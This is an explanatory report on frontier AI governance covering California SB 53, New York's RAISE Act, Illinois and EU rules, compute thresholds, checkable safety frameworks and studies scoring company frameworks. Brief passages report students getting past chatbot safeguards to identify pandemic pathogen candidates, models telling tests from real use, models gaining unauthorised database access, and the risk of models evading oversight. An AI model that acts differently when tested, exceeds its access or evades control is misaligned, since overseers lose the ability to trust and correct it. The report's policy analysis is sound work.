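# Safety and security as requirements in AI governance: what developers must disclose and how companies and governments share the work

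## What it means to require safety and security

AI governance consists of the laws, agreements and company rules for building and releasing AI systems. Much of it now concerns frontier models, the general-purpose systems that a handful of companies train with the largest amounts of computing power. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Until recently each developer chose how thoroughly to test its models and how well to guard them, but legislators have begun to limit that choice. In September 2025 California enacted *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, the first American state law aimed specifically at frontier models. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union has a broader regime.

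### Safety, security and where they meet

Safety means preventing an AI system from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or actions no one told it to take. Security means protecting the system, its weights and the computers around it from theft, tampering and intrusion. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

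*SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for the bill's September hearing, describes a safety failure in a classroom exercise at MIT. Students used chatbots to find out whether people without special training could get help making a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. Within an hour, they had bypassed the safeguards and identified four candidates. The exercise did not test whether they could have made any of them in a laboratory. The fault lay in what the chatbots would do for an ordinary user, since nobody broke into any system.

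If an employee copies an unreleased model onto a drive and sells it to a rival company, that is a costly security failure for the developer. But the model behaves exactly as before, and no member of the public is worse off yet.

Safety and security overlap when the buyer of a stolen model wants to do harm with it rather than compete with its developer. Some of a model's safeguards are filters and monitoring that run on the developer's servers, so they don't come with the stolen weights. The rest are habits of refusal trained into the weights, and further training can remove them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the same mechanism in models whose developers publish the weights. The developer can no longer see how people use the model, and a single modified copy can spread to a large number of users. The paper adds that running and retraining the largest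 models takes so much computing power and skill that the risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors. This is more reassuring about open release than about theft, since anyone able to steal a frontier model from a well-guarded company is probably well resourced too.

California's legislature put safety and security failures into one legal category, the "critical safety incident", which a developer must report to the state. The category includes loss of control over a model and unauthorised access to its weights, but only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result, so a theft of weights that hurts nobody does not meet that part of the definition.

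*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) instead divides the field by intent, with safety as protection from unintentional harm and security as protection from deliberate harm. By that definition, the MIT exercise exposed a security problem, because the students were playing people who meant to do damage. Neither usage is wrong, but for someone drafting duties it is more useful to ask whether the public or the system needs protecting, because the answer shows who must do the work. Protecting the public falls to those who train and test the model, while protecting the system falls to those who look after the company's networks, staff access and buildings.

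### What turns a practice into a requirement

When a developer tests its models carefully because its staff think it is right, that is good practice. Testing becomes a governance requirement when a particular party has a duty to do it, there is a standard to meet, other people can inspect the evidence, and failure has a consequence. SB 53 has all four elements, though their strength varies widely.

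The duty falls mainly on "large frontier developers", roughly companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties.

California requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, a document on how they assess severe risks and what they do about them. The Legislature specified ten topics that the framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the protection of unreleased weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company. Each developer decides how to address these topics, so the state holds the company to rules the company wrote itself. The developer may change its framework, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

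Outsiders get evidence through transparency obligations, which are legal duties to disclose specified information, either to the public or in confidence to an authority. These duties do not in themselves oblige anyone to make a model safer. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish its framework and a report with each new model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models in internal use. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but must keep the full text for five years. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about the risks or its compliance.

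The state attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. For a company at the revenue threshold, one maximum penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. For the leading developers that amount is negligible, though violations and bad publicity can add up. The penalty clause names only large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical incidents, but the clause sets no fine for failing to do so.

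### The case for a public duty, and the case against

The main reason to make safety a public duty is that most of the people a frontier model might hurt did not build it, buy it or invest in it. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders an externality. SB 53 addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Such incidents include a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The statute does not count a fall in share value as damage, and investors, unlike the people injured in such an incident, accepted the risk of losses when they bought shares.

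Developers also know things that nobody else can find out, because they test a model before anyone outside has seen it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the tobacco industry, where the suppression of independent research limited consumers' choices and undermined state policy, and with energy companies, whose internal documents recorded the risks of climate change. The report does not attribute the same motives to AI companies, many of which have called for transparency themselves. Even without bad faith, though, a company that alone holds a worrying test result will sometimes have a commercial reason to delay sharing it. Test results have also become harder to interpret. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert assessment with contributors from over 30 countries, found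 that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. A statement that a model passed is therefore less informative than it used to be, unless outsiders can see how the developer ran the test.

Competition is another argument for making safety and security a legal requirement. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, wrote in support of SB 53 that without such a law companies could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up. Anthropic had its own interest in the bill, because it already did most of what the bill required and its rivals would be bound by it. But the worry has some support. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine state, international and industry frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2025 index in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale risks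 such as biological or cyber terrorism.

Opponents of these requirements argue that rules become fixed while the technology is still changing. In New York, for example, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, state legislators added a special category to their bill for "distilled" models, which learn from the outputs of larger ones. CSIS points out that the category might have missed small, powerful models made in some other way, and New York dropped it from the final text. Had it stayed, it would have tied the law to the engineering methods of early 2025. The California Report draws on the history of the internet to argue that governments should act early because early design choices persist. But early regulatory choices persist too, so the same history also supports the case for waiting.

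Opponents also fear that compliance work will displace engineering. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations told legislators that SB 53 could lead to a $1 million fine for a paperwork error, that a company may not know all the facts of an incident within the 15-day reporting deadline, and that quarterly risk summaries were unnecessary. They asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. They also raised a security objection to this safety rule that deserves serious attention, warning that a state office holding confidential risk assessments would attract criminals and foreign governments.

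Nobody could have measured in September 2025 how much engineering time the law would consume, because no developer had yet worked under such a statute. Companies with revenues above $500 million could probably bear the burden, and several of them already published frameworks and model reports voluntarily. California first tried a law that would have prescribed how engineers build a model, then settled on one that requires companies to disclose what they do. Both objections are much stronger against the first kind of law than against the second.

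### From voluntary commitments to a statute

AI safety and security requirements began as voluntary commitments. In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the Biden White House that they would test their models before release and guard unreleased weights. That autumn President Biden issued an executive order on AI, since rescinded, and most of the state bills later borrowed its computing threshold. Governments also met that autumn at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. At the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish their own safety frameworks. CSIS counts 20 signatories.

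These promises had a named party and a loose standard, but no penalty for breaking them. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, later graded companies on how well they had kept the Seoul commitments. It gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. The group also campaigned for SB 53, so it was not a neutral examiner, but the lack of an official one is part of the problem.

California's first attempt at a statute, SB 1047, reached Governor Gavin Newsom in 2024. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would have required developers to have safety protocols before training began, including the ability to shut a model down completely. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required developers to hire outside auditors, and created a state board to oversee the scheme. Penalties could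 have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 per cent for repeat offences. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that critics thought the shutdown requirement was technically infeasible and would hinder open-source development.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, it could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. But in the same message he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he asked for rules based on stronger evidence. He then commissioned a group of scholars to work out what those rules might look like.

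### Trust but verify

The group published the California Report in June 2025. The report took no position on any particular bill. It started from what the first *International AI Safety Report* had called the evidence dilemma. If governments act early, on thin evidence, their measures may be useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, a sudden leap in what models can do may leave society unprepared or make harm impossible to prevent.

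Bommasani and colleagues propose policies that generate evidence, an approach they call "trust but verify." It relies on developers' expertise and lets them devise their own ways of managing risk, but gives outsiders the means to check the results through published information, third-party evaluation, whistleblower protection, and a system for reporting harmful events after release. They also define evidence broadly, since people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive harm without watching one explode. Their definition includes modelling, adversarial testing and the history of other industries.

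This is a good answer to one half of the dilemma. If danger builds up gradually, a state that collects reports will see it coming and can tighten its rules. If danger arrives suddenly, the reports won't help the state act in time. Evidence also has to reach someone who can act on it. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology reviews each year whether the definitions of a frontier model and its developers still fit, but it can only recommend changes, which the legislature has to pass.

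SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, relies more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement, along with a maximum penalty of $10 million. The final text requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess risk, but not to use them. Legislators also removed contractors from the whistleblower provisions. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted, those provisions therefore don't protect outside auditors or red-teamers, the people whom companies hire to attack a model and find its faults. Legislators also narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, which reduces paperwork but loses some of the early warnings that the approach is meant to collect.

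*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the California Report, nonetheless calls the law a critical first step. It also notes that risks that were hypothetical when the law passed have since been documented: models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. The complaint that California acted too soon therefore looks much weaker than it did in 2025.

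### The regimes now in place

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives 1 January 2026 as SB 53's effective date. The final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. Davis Polk, a law firm, reports that the governor signed it in March 2026.

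Illinois went further than California by restoring the independent audit that California had cut. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to make large developers pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) interprets this as a move from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to demonstrate that their processes work. The framework and audit duties start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

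The European Union combines a binding law with a voluntary code. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, manage their risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act defines these duties broadly and leaves the specific measures to the code.

At the federal level, the United States relies on public-private partnerships, which are standing, voluntary arrangements in which companies and government bodies share information, testing or defensive work. CSIS reports that by June 2026 five developers had agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate models before release. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Its signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026,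 according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Members of Congress have introduced bills, but Congress has passed no counterpart to the state laws.

| Regime | Dates | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Agreed May 2024 | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | Enacted June 2024; duties on general-purpose models apply since August 2025 | Binding |
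| EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models | Published July 2025 | Voluntary, as a way to comply with the Act |
| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 | Binding |
| New York RAISE Act | Final version signed 27 March 2026; in force from 1 January 2027 | Enacted, not yet in force |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Signed 6 July 2026; in force from 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Enacted, not yet in force |
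| US testing agreements with five developers | In place by June 2026 | Voluntary |
| US executive order on government access to models before release | Issued June 2026 | Voluntary for companies |
| White House accord with six companies | Reported 30 September 2026 | Voluntary |

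## Deciding which developers and models are covered

Companies need to be able to tell whether a law on frontier models applies to them. Legislators can base the test on the computing power used in training, the developer's revenue, what the model can do, or what people use it for. California, New York and Illinois use computing power to determine which models are covered, then revenue to determine which developers have the heaviest duties. The EU also uses computing power, with a lower threshold, and its regulators can add individual models to those covered.

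### The tests in each law

SB 53 defines a "foundation model" as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in total, where an operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53*, a law firm's compliance guide, advises companies to estimate the computing power behind every foundation model they have trained or modified, then check last year's revenue.

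New York's RAISE Act, Article 44-B of the state's General Business Law, now has the same two tests. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the version the legislature first passed, in 2025, defined a large developer as a company that had spent over $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the 2026 amendment replaced this spending test with California's revenue test, which covers fewer developers. Illinois also followed California, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

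Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. CSIS notes that the EU can also designate smaller models as carrying systemic risk.

| Law | Models | Developers with the heaviest duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million, affiliates included |
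| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million, affiliates included |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, or by designation | Any developer of such a model |

### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate its total before training begins, with a standard approximation:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

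The parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the formula should use the number of active parameters.

A model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens therefore uses

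6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations,

which is 4 per cent below the American line. Suppose the developer then spends another 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards its successes. The total rises to 1.06 × 10^26, so the model crosses the line if later training counts.

The RAISE Act's text, as published by the New York State Senate, counts "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" along with the original training run. California counts the same things, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

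New York's definition of a frontier developer also includes anyone who has started training a model and intends to use enough computing power to pass the threshold. If the company in the example planned its reinforcement learning from the start, it was a frontier developer on the first day of training. In the EU, the same model would pass the threshold about a tenth of the way through its original run.

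The formula does not work as well for reinforcement learning, where much of the computing power goes into generating the model's attempts. "Computing for" reinforcement learning most naturally includes those attempts. It is less clear whether a developer must also count the computing power it used to generate artificial training data with another model. The answer could determine whether a company at 9.6 × 10^25 is covered, though it matters little for one at 5 × 10^25.

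### What the law means by catastrophic risk

None of these tests measures how dangerous a model is. Models above 10^26 operations are frontier models and those below are not, regardless of the danger they pose. The law addresses danger in its definition of catastrophic risk, which determines what a large developer has to assess and manage once the law applies to it.

The definition that California and New York share, with its thresholds of more than fifty people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in property damage in a single incident, covers only risks that arise from a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model. The model must also materially contribute to the harm by doing one of the following:

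- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or acts without such oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find in substantially similar form somewhere other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

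This definition is narrow. If a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network, a human is overseeing the attack, so it falls outside the second category however many patients die. Expert help to a human attacker counts only when the attacker wants one of the four kinds of weapon. The words "single incident" also exclude a long series of smaller thefts, even if the losses add up to several billion dollars.

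The EU's definition is much broader and, according to CSIS, includes infrastructure disruption, violations of rights, environmental harm and large-scale manipulation. The American definition is easier to apply, since a company can at least ask whether a scenario would kill more than fifty people. But its treatment of cyberattacks is hard to defend as easier to apply, because the number of victims doesn't depend on how closely the attacker supervised the model.

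### What speaks for each trigger

In comments on the draft of the California Report, the legal research group LawAI suggested that a definition of covered models should track risk, resist circumvention, be clear and be flexible. A definition based on computing power is strongest on clarity, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before it commits the money, and nobody has to agree on what counts as dangerous. It tracks risk less precisely. More computing power has generally produced more capable models, but better methods let later developers reach the same capability with less. LawAI calls compute thresholds "an excellent initial filter" and regards capability evaluations as a particularly promising complement.

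A developer's revenue is no guide to what its model can do. The argument for using it is that a company with few staff and no profits may struggle to run a full compliance programme. This is less persuasive because frontier training is expensive, and a company that can pay for 10^26 operations can probably pay for legal help too. The test also lags, since a company that first passes $500 million during 2027 does not become a large developer until January 2028.

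Counting affiliates prevents a large corporation from avoiding the test by training its models in a small subsidiary. But New York defines affiliation by control, so an investor with a large minority stake counts toward the total only if it controls the developer.

Measured capability comes closest to what legislators care about, but someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law requires it to be tested. If the developer runs those tests, it has a reason to find nothing, and models that can recognise a test make the results harder to trust. The states have given capability a secondary role, which seems right. Computing power determines which developers must look for dangerous capabilities, and each large developer's framework sets out what happens if the developer finds them.

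Use-based rules place duties on whoever applies AI to a sensitive task. Colorado's 2024 AI Act took this approach, covering systems used in areas such as employment, credit and education. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that supporters of use-based rules argue they leave developers free to experiment, while supporters of model-based rules reply that putting the burden on developers leaves everyone else free to adopt the technology. Carnegie finds serious objections to both, and warns that use-based rules can often be much more onerous.

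Use-based rules may work for discrimination in hiring, where the employer is a known business that a regulator can inspect. They work poorly for catastrophic risk, because someone building a biological weapon will ignore a requirement to file an impact assessment, and if a model escapes its developer's control, there may be no user to regulate.

### Registering in New York

New York has added a requirement that large developers identify themselves. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), section 1428 of the General Business Law, bars them from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. They must also pay a share of the state's cost of administering the law.

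Governor Kathy Hochul announced the opening of the registration portal on 10 November 2026, in a press release that the State University of New York carried as *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026). Large developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the RAISE Act takes effect, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The statement gives the developer's names and addresses and three contacts who can answer the state's questions. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more, or who did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company need list only owners of 50 per cent or more, so many will have no one to list. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership changes or the information materially changes.

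The register will give officials a contact at each registered company, but it relies on companies to calculate correctly whether they are covered. The statute does not list training compute or revenue among the register's contents, though the office that runs it can ask for more information. If a company wrongly calculates its total as 9.9 × 10^25 operations, it will not register, and officials using the register will be unable to distinguish it from a company with no frontier model.

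### Hard cases

Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can produce a capable model with less computing power. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a fiftieth of the American threshold and less than a fifth of the European one. The American definitions count the computing power used to train a model and any earlier model that the developer modified to make it. A small model trained from scratch is not a modification of the larger model, so the larger model's computing power apparently doesn't count. The small model would not be covered even if a large frontier developer made it, because the duties apply only to frontier models.

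New York's 2025 text included a clause on distilled models meant to close this gap, but legislators later dropped it. Mondaq reports that the clause covered a smaller model if it had similar or equivalent capabilities and cost more than $5 million in computing power. The EU can still designate such a model if its regulators notice it.

A company that downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it also escapes the American duties in most cases. Under New York's definition, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. A company that retrains someone else's frontier model with a thousandth of the original computing power falls far short, even if the retraining removes the model's refusals. The original developer keeps its duties but cannot control the altered copy. Legislators had a good reason not to cover every fine-tuner, since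 that would burden businesses that only want a better customer-service assistant. A rule limited to those who remove safeguards and publish the resulting model would avoid most of that burden.

State laws can apply to foreign developers. The RAISE Act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, so an overseas company can be covered without having an office there. The revenue test does not distinguish between American and foreign income. Crowell & Moring conclude that the three state laws reach effectively any major frontier developer in the world. But a state attorney general may find it very difficult to collect a penalty from a developer with no staff, assets or paying customers in the United States.

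A capable model that a company keeps for its own use is still a frontier model, because the compute test depends on training, not release. But some duties start only when the developer makes a model available to others. New York's RAISE Act also has a geographical limit, so it does not apply if a company trains a model in Texas and only its staff in San Francisco use it.

The revenue test can also miss a company that spends billions on research but has nothing to sell. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a bill, introduced at the end of October 2026 but not enacted, that would cover frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on development over three years. Spending is a better test here than revenue because a company has to pay for a model before earning anything from it.

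### Keeping the thresholds current

Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models today were trained with more than 10^26 operations, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold will cover more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. Better training methods will also let developers build dangerous models that fall below it. Raising the threshold would exclude more of the models behind the frontier, but it would also miss more of the dangerous ones.

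California's legislators acknowledged in the statute's findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. LawAI recommends regular reviews by a designated body with the expertise and information to update the definition. California's reviews can lead only to recommendations, as the National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) notes. New York's office must publish an annual report, including any amendments it recommends, starting in January 2028. If the projections hold, about 30 models will have passed the threshold by then.

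## Writing a safety framework that outsiders can check

California can fine a large frontier developer for breaking its own safety framework, but nobody can prove a breach if the framework's wording fits any behaviour. It is still legally unclear what would count as a violation, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues noted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

### What a framework must contain

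SB 53, in the copy held by the Emerging Technology Observatory, requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them;
3. applying mitigations based on the results;
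4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
7. securing unreleased weights;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. setting up internal governance to make sure that staff follow these processes;
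10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The requirement to "describe how it approaches" a matter is not very demanding, since a developer can meet it by promising to consult third parties "where appropriate." The threat of a fine gives the developer's lawyers a reason to prefer such vague wording.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers that sign it to define measurable tiers for each major risk, based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be beyond any the model has reached, so that the developer plans for a more dangerous model than the one it has. The developer must also estimate when it will have such a model. Each year it must check whether it has followed its own framework and record any lapses and the reasons for them.

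| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | The developer sets them; they need not be measurable | Measurable tiers, at least one not yet reached |
| Decision to proceed | Describe how assessments enter into it | Proceed only if risks are acceptable, with a safety margin |
| Review | At least once a year | At least every 12 months after release, sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework |
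| Changes | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change | Add a changelog of how and why, a version number and a date |
| Regulator's copy | The published text | Unredacted, within five business days |
| Public copy | Full text, with redactions explained | A summary, where necessary |

The last row, from the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, describes a weakness in the Code for anyone outside the Commission. The public may see only a summary of a European framework, even though the full version must contain something measurable. California lets the public read the whole framework, but it may contain nothing measurable. A developer covered by both regimes could solve this by writing one framework to the European standard and publishing it in full.

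### Making a vague promise checkable

Consider a promise invented for illustration, but built from phrases that are common in real frameworks:

> We regularly test our safeguards against biological misuse and may restrict a model if they prove inadequate.

A developer could test once in three years, find that the safeguards fail, do nothing, and still keep this promise. "Regularly" allows any interval, "inadequate" is undefined, and "may" makes the response optional.

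The "we" in this sentence could be anyone in a company of several thousand people, so the promise should name a post, such as the head of safeguards, whose holder must order the test and be accountable for it.

The next part is a trigger, the event that makes a test due. For example, the head of safeguards could order a test before the release of any model in the company's high biological-risk tier, and every six months while the model remains available. Stelling and colleagues gave their highest marks for evaluation frequency to Anthropic and Naver, a South Korean company. Anthropic tied its tests both to elapsed time and to growth in effective computing power, while Naver promised to test every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. The framework also has to define the terms in the trigger. If it doesn't say what puts a model in the high tier, the developer can avoid the test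 by leaving the model out of that tier.

The company must also specify the test in its promise. For example, an outside laboratory might ask the model 300 prohibited questions, using the best jailbreaks it can find (prompts that get around a model's refusals). The company must not see the questions before the test, or it could train the model to refuse those 300 and little else.

The threshold is the result that counts as failure. Here it could be a single answer that the laboratory's graders judge to be of real help. The number of questions determines how much a pass is worth. Safeguards that fail on 1 per cent of questions would still get through 100 questions without a failure 37 per cent of the time, because

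0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

With 300 questions the chance falls to about 5 per cent, but only if the questions are a fair sample of what a real attacker would ask, which is hard to guarantee. Promising a result on a specified test is therefore better than promising a true failure rate, which nobody can observe.

The consequence and the deadline complete the promise:

> The head of safeguards will have an outside laboratory test the safeguards of any model in our high biological-risk tier, before release and every six months while it is available. The laboratory will use 300 prohibited questions that we have not seen and the best jailbreaks it can find. If the model gives real help with even one question, we will not release it or, if it is already available, we will suspend public access within 72 hours. We will publish the date and result of every test within 30 days.

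An outsider can now check whether the developer has kept its promise. The developer has broken it if seven months pass without a published test, or if the laboratory reports a failure and the model is still available four days later. Outside verification is needed to establish whether the laboratory is competent and independent.

The promise could still be a bad one. Suspending a model used by millions of people because of one answer may be excessive, and blocking its biology functions might be enough. Measurable thresholds can also be far too lax. At the end of 2025, xAI's framework set a deployment standard that anyone could check, but it only required the model's dishonesty rate to be below 50 per cent on a benchmark called MASK.

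### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI assessed the frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit. They used 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0 per cent, for no mention, to 100 per cent, and gave firm commitments more credit than discretionary ones. One researcher first scored three of the headings and another scored the fourth, governance. Two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

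Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, and OpenAI was second with 33. Google DeepMind scored 20, xAI 16 and Cohere, in last place, 8. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve companies had written for each criterion.

| Heading | Median | Highest score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% | 47% |
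| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% | 54% |

The companies scored lowest on the parts of a framework that would be most useful to an outsider. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, because they relied on words such as "severe" without defining them. None scored above 10 per cent on numerical thresholds for safeguards against misuse. Nine scored zero on looking for kinds of risk they had not already listed, and the median score for measures against loss of control was 6 per cent. All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

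They did better at explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, and ten of the twelve scored at least 50 per cent on this. But a clear decision procedure doesn't tell an outsider much if the people following it can accept any level of risk. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors. Anthropic, for example, reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a competitor without equivalent safeguards had already created the same danger. If several companies have such a clause, one company's lapse can allow the others to lower their safeguards.

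The totals are low partly because the criteria are demanding. Nuclear operators have had decades to develop their procedures, and some criteria require things that may not yet be possible, such as a numerical estimate of the risk of losing control of a model. Falling short of the 54 per cent peer ceiling is harder to excuse, because at least one company has already written each provision that counts towards it. However, a company far from the frontier can more easily promise an annual audit, or a strict threshold that its models will not reach for years, and companies outside the leading five had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria.

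Stelling and colleagues graded what companies wrote, so a company would score badly for a thin document even if its staff were careful, and well for a detailed one it ignored. They cite xAI, which committed to share evaluation results but then released its Grok 4 model without a model card. They also did not judge whether a threshold was in the right place. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 per cent, which is a reason to treat that ranking with some caution.

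The scores also go out of date quickly. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities, and xAI removed the thresholds from the final framework it published in August.

### Measuring silent revision

Developers may have good reasons to change a framework, but outsiders need to know what changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, set out to measure how often readers could learn this from a developer's own account of a revision. Zhu collected every retrievable public version of the twelve companies' frameworks, along with the changelog, announcement or marked-up copy that came with each one.

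Zhu defined a commitment as any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, however weakly. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies, recording whether each was kept, grew stronger, grew weaker, moved to another document or disappeared, and which ones were new. A change was material if it altered a commitment's scope, its trigger, who had to act, how firmly they were bound to act, what the company would disclose or what followed from a result.

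Each material change then went into one of three classes. It was announced if a reader of the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction. It was partly announced if the account named the commitment, or the group it belonged to, without giving the direction or substance. Otherwise it was silent. The silent revision rate comes in two forms:

strict rate = (partly announced + silent) / all material changes

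lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Suppose a developer makes 20 material changes and announces 7 fully, 7 partly and 6 not at all. The strict omission rate, which includes the partly announced changes, is (7 + 6) / 20 = 65 per cent. The lenient rate, which excludes them, is 6 / 20 = 30 per cent.

The real figures are almost the same. Eight of the twelve revisions came with some account of the changes, and those eight contained 392 material changes. The companies announced 140, partly announced 134 and left out 118. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, was therefore 64 per cent, and the lenient rate, which counts only the changes left out, was 30 per cent.

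| Revision | Material changes | Words in the account | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 4,710 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 14,274 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 1,971 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 863 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 358 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 1,353 | 67% | 42% |
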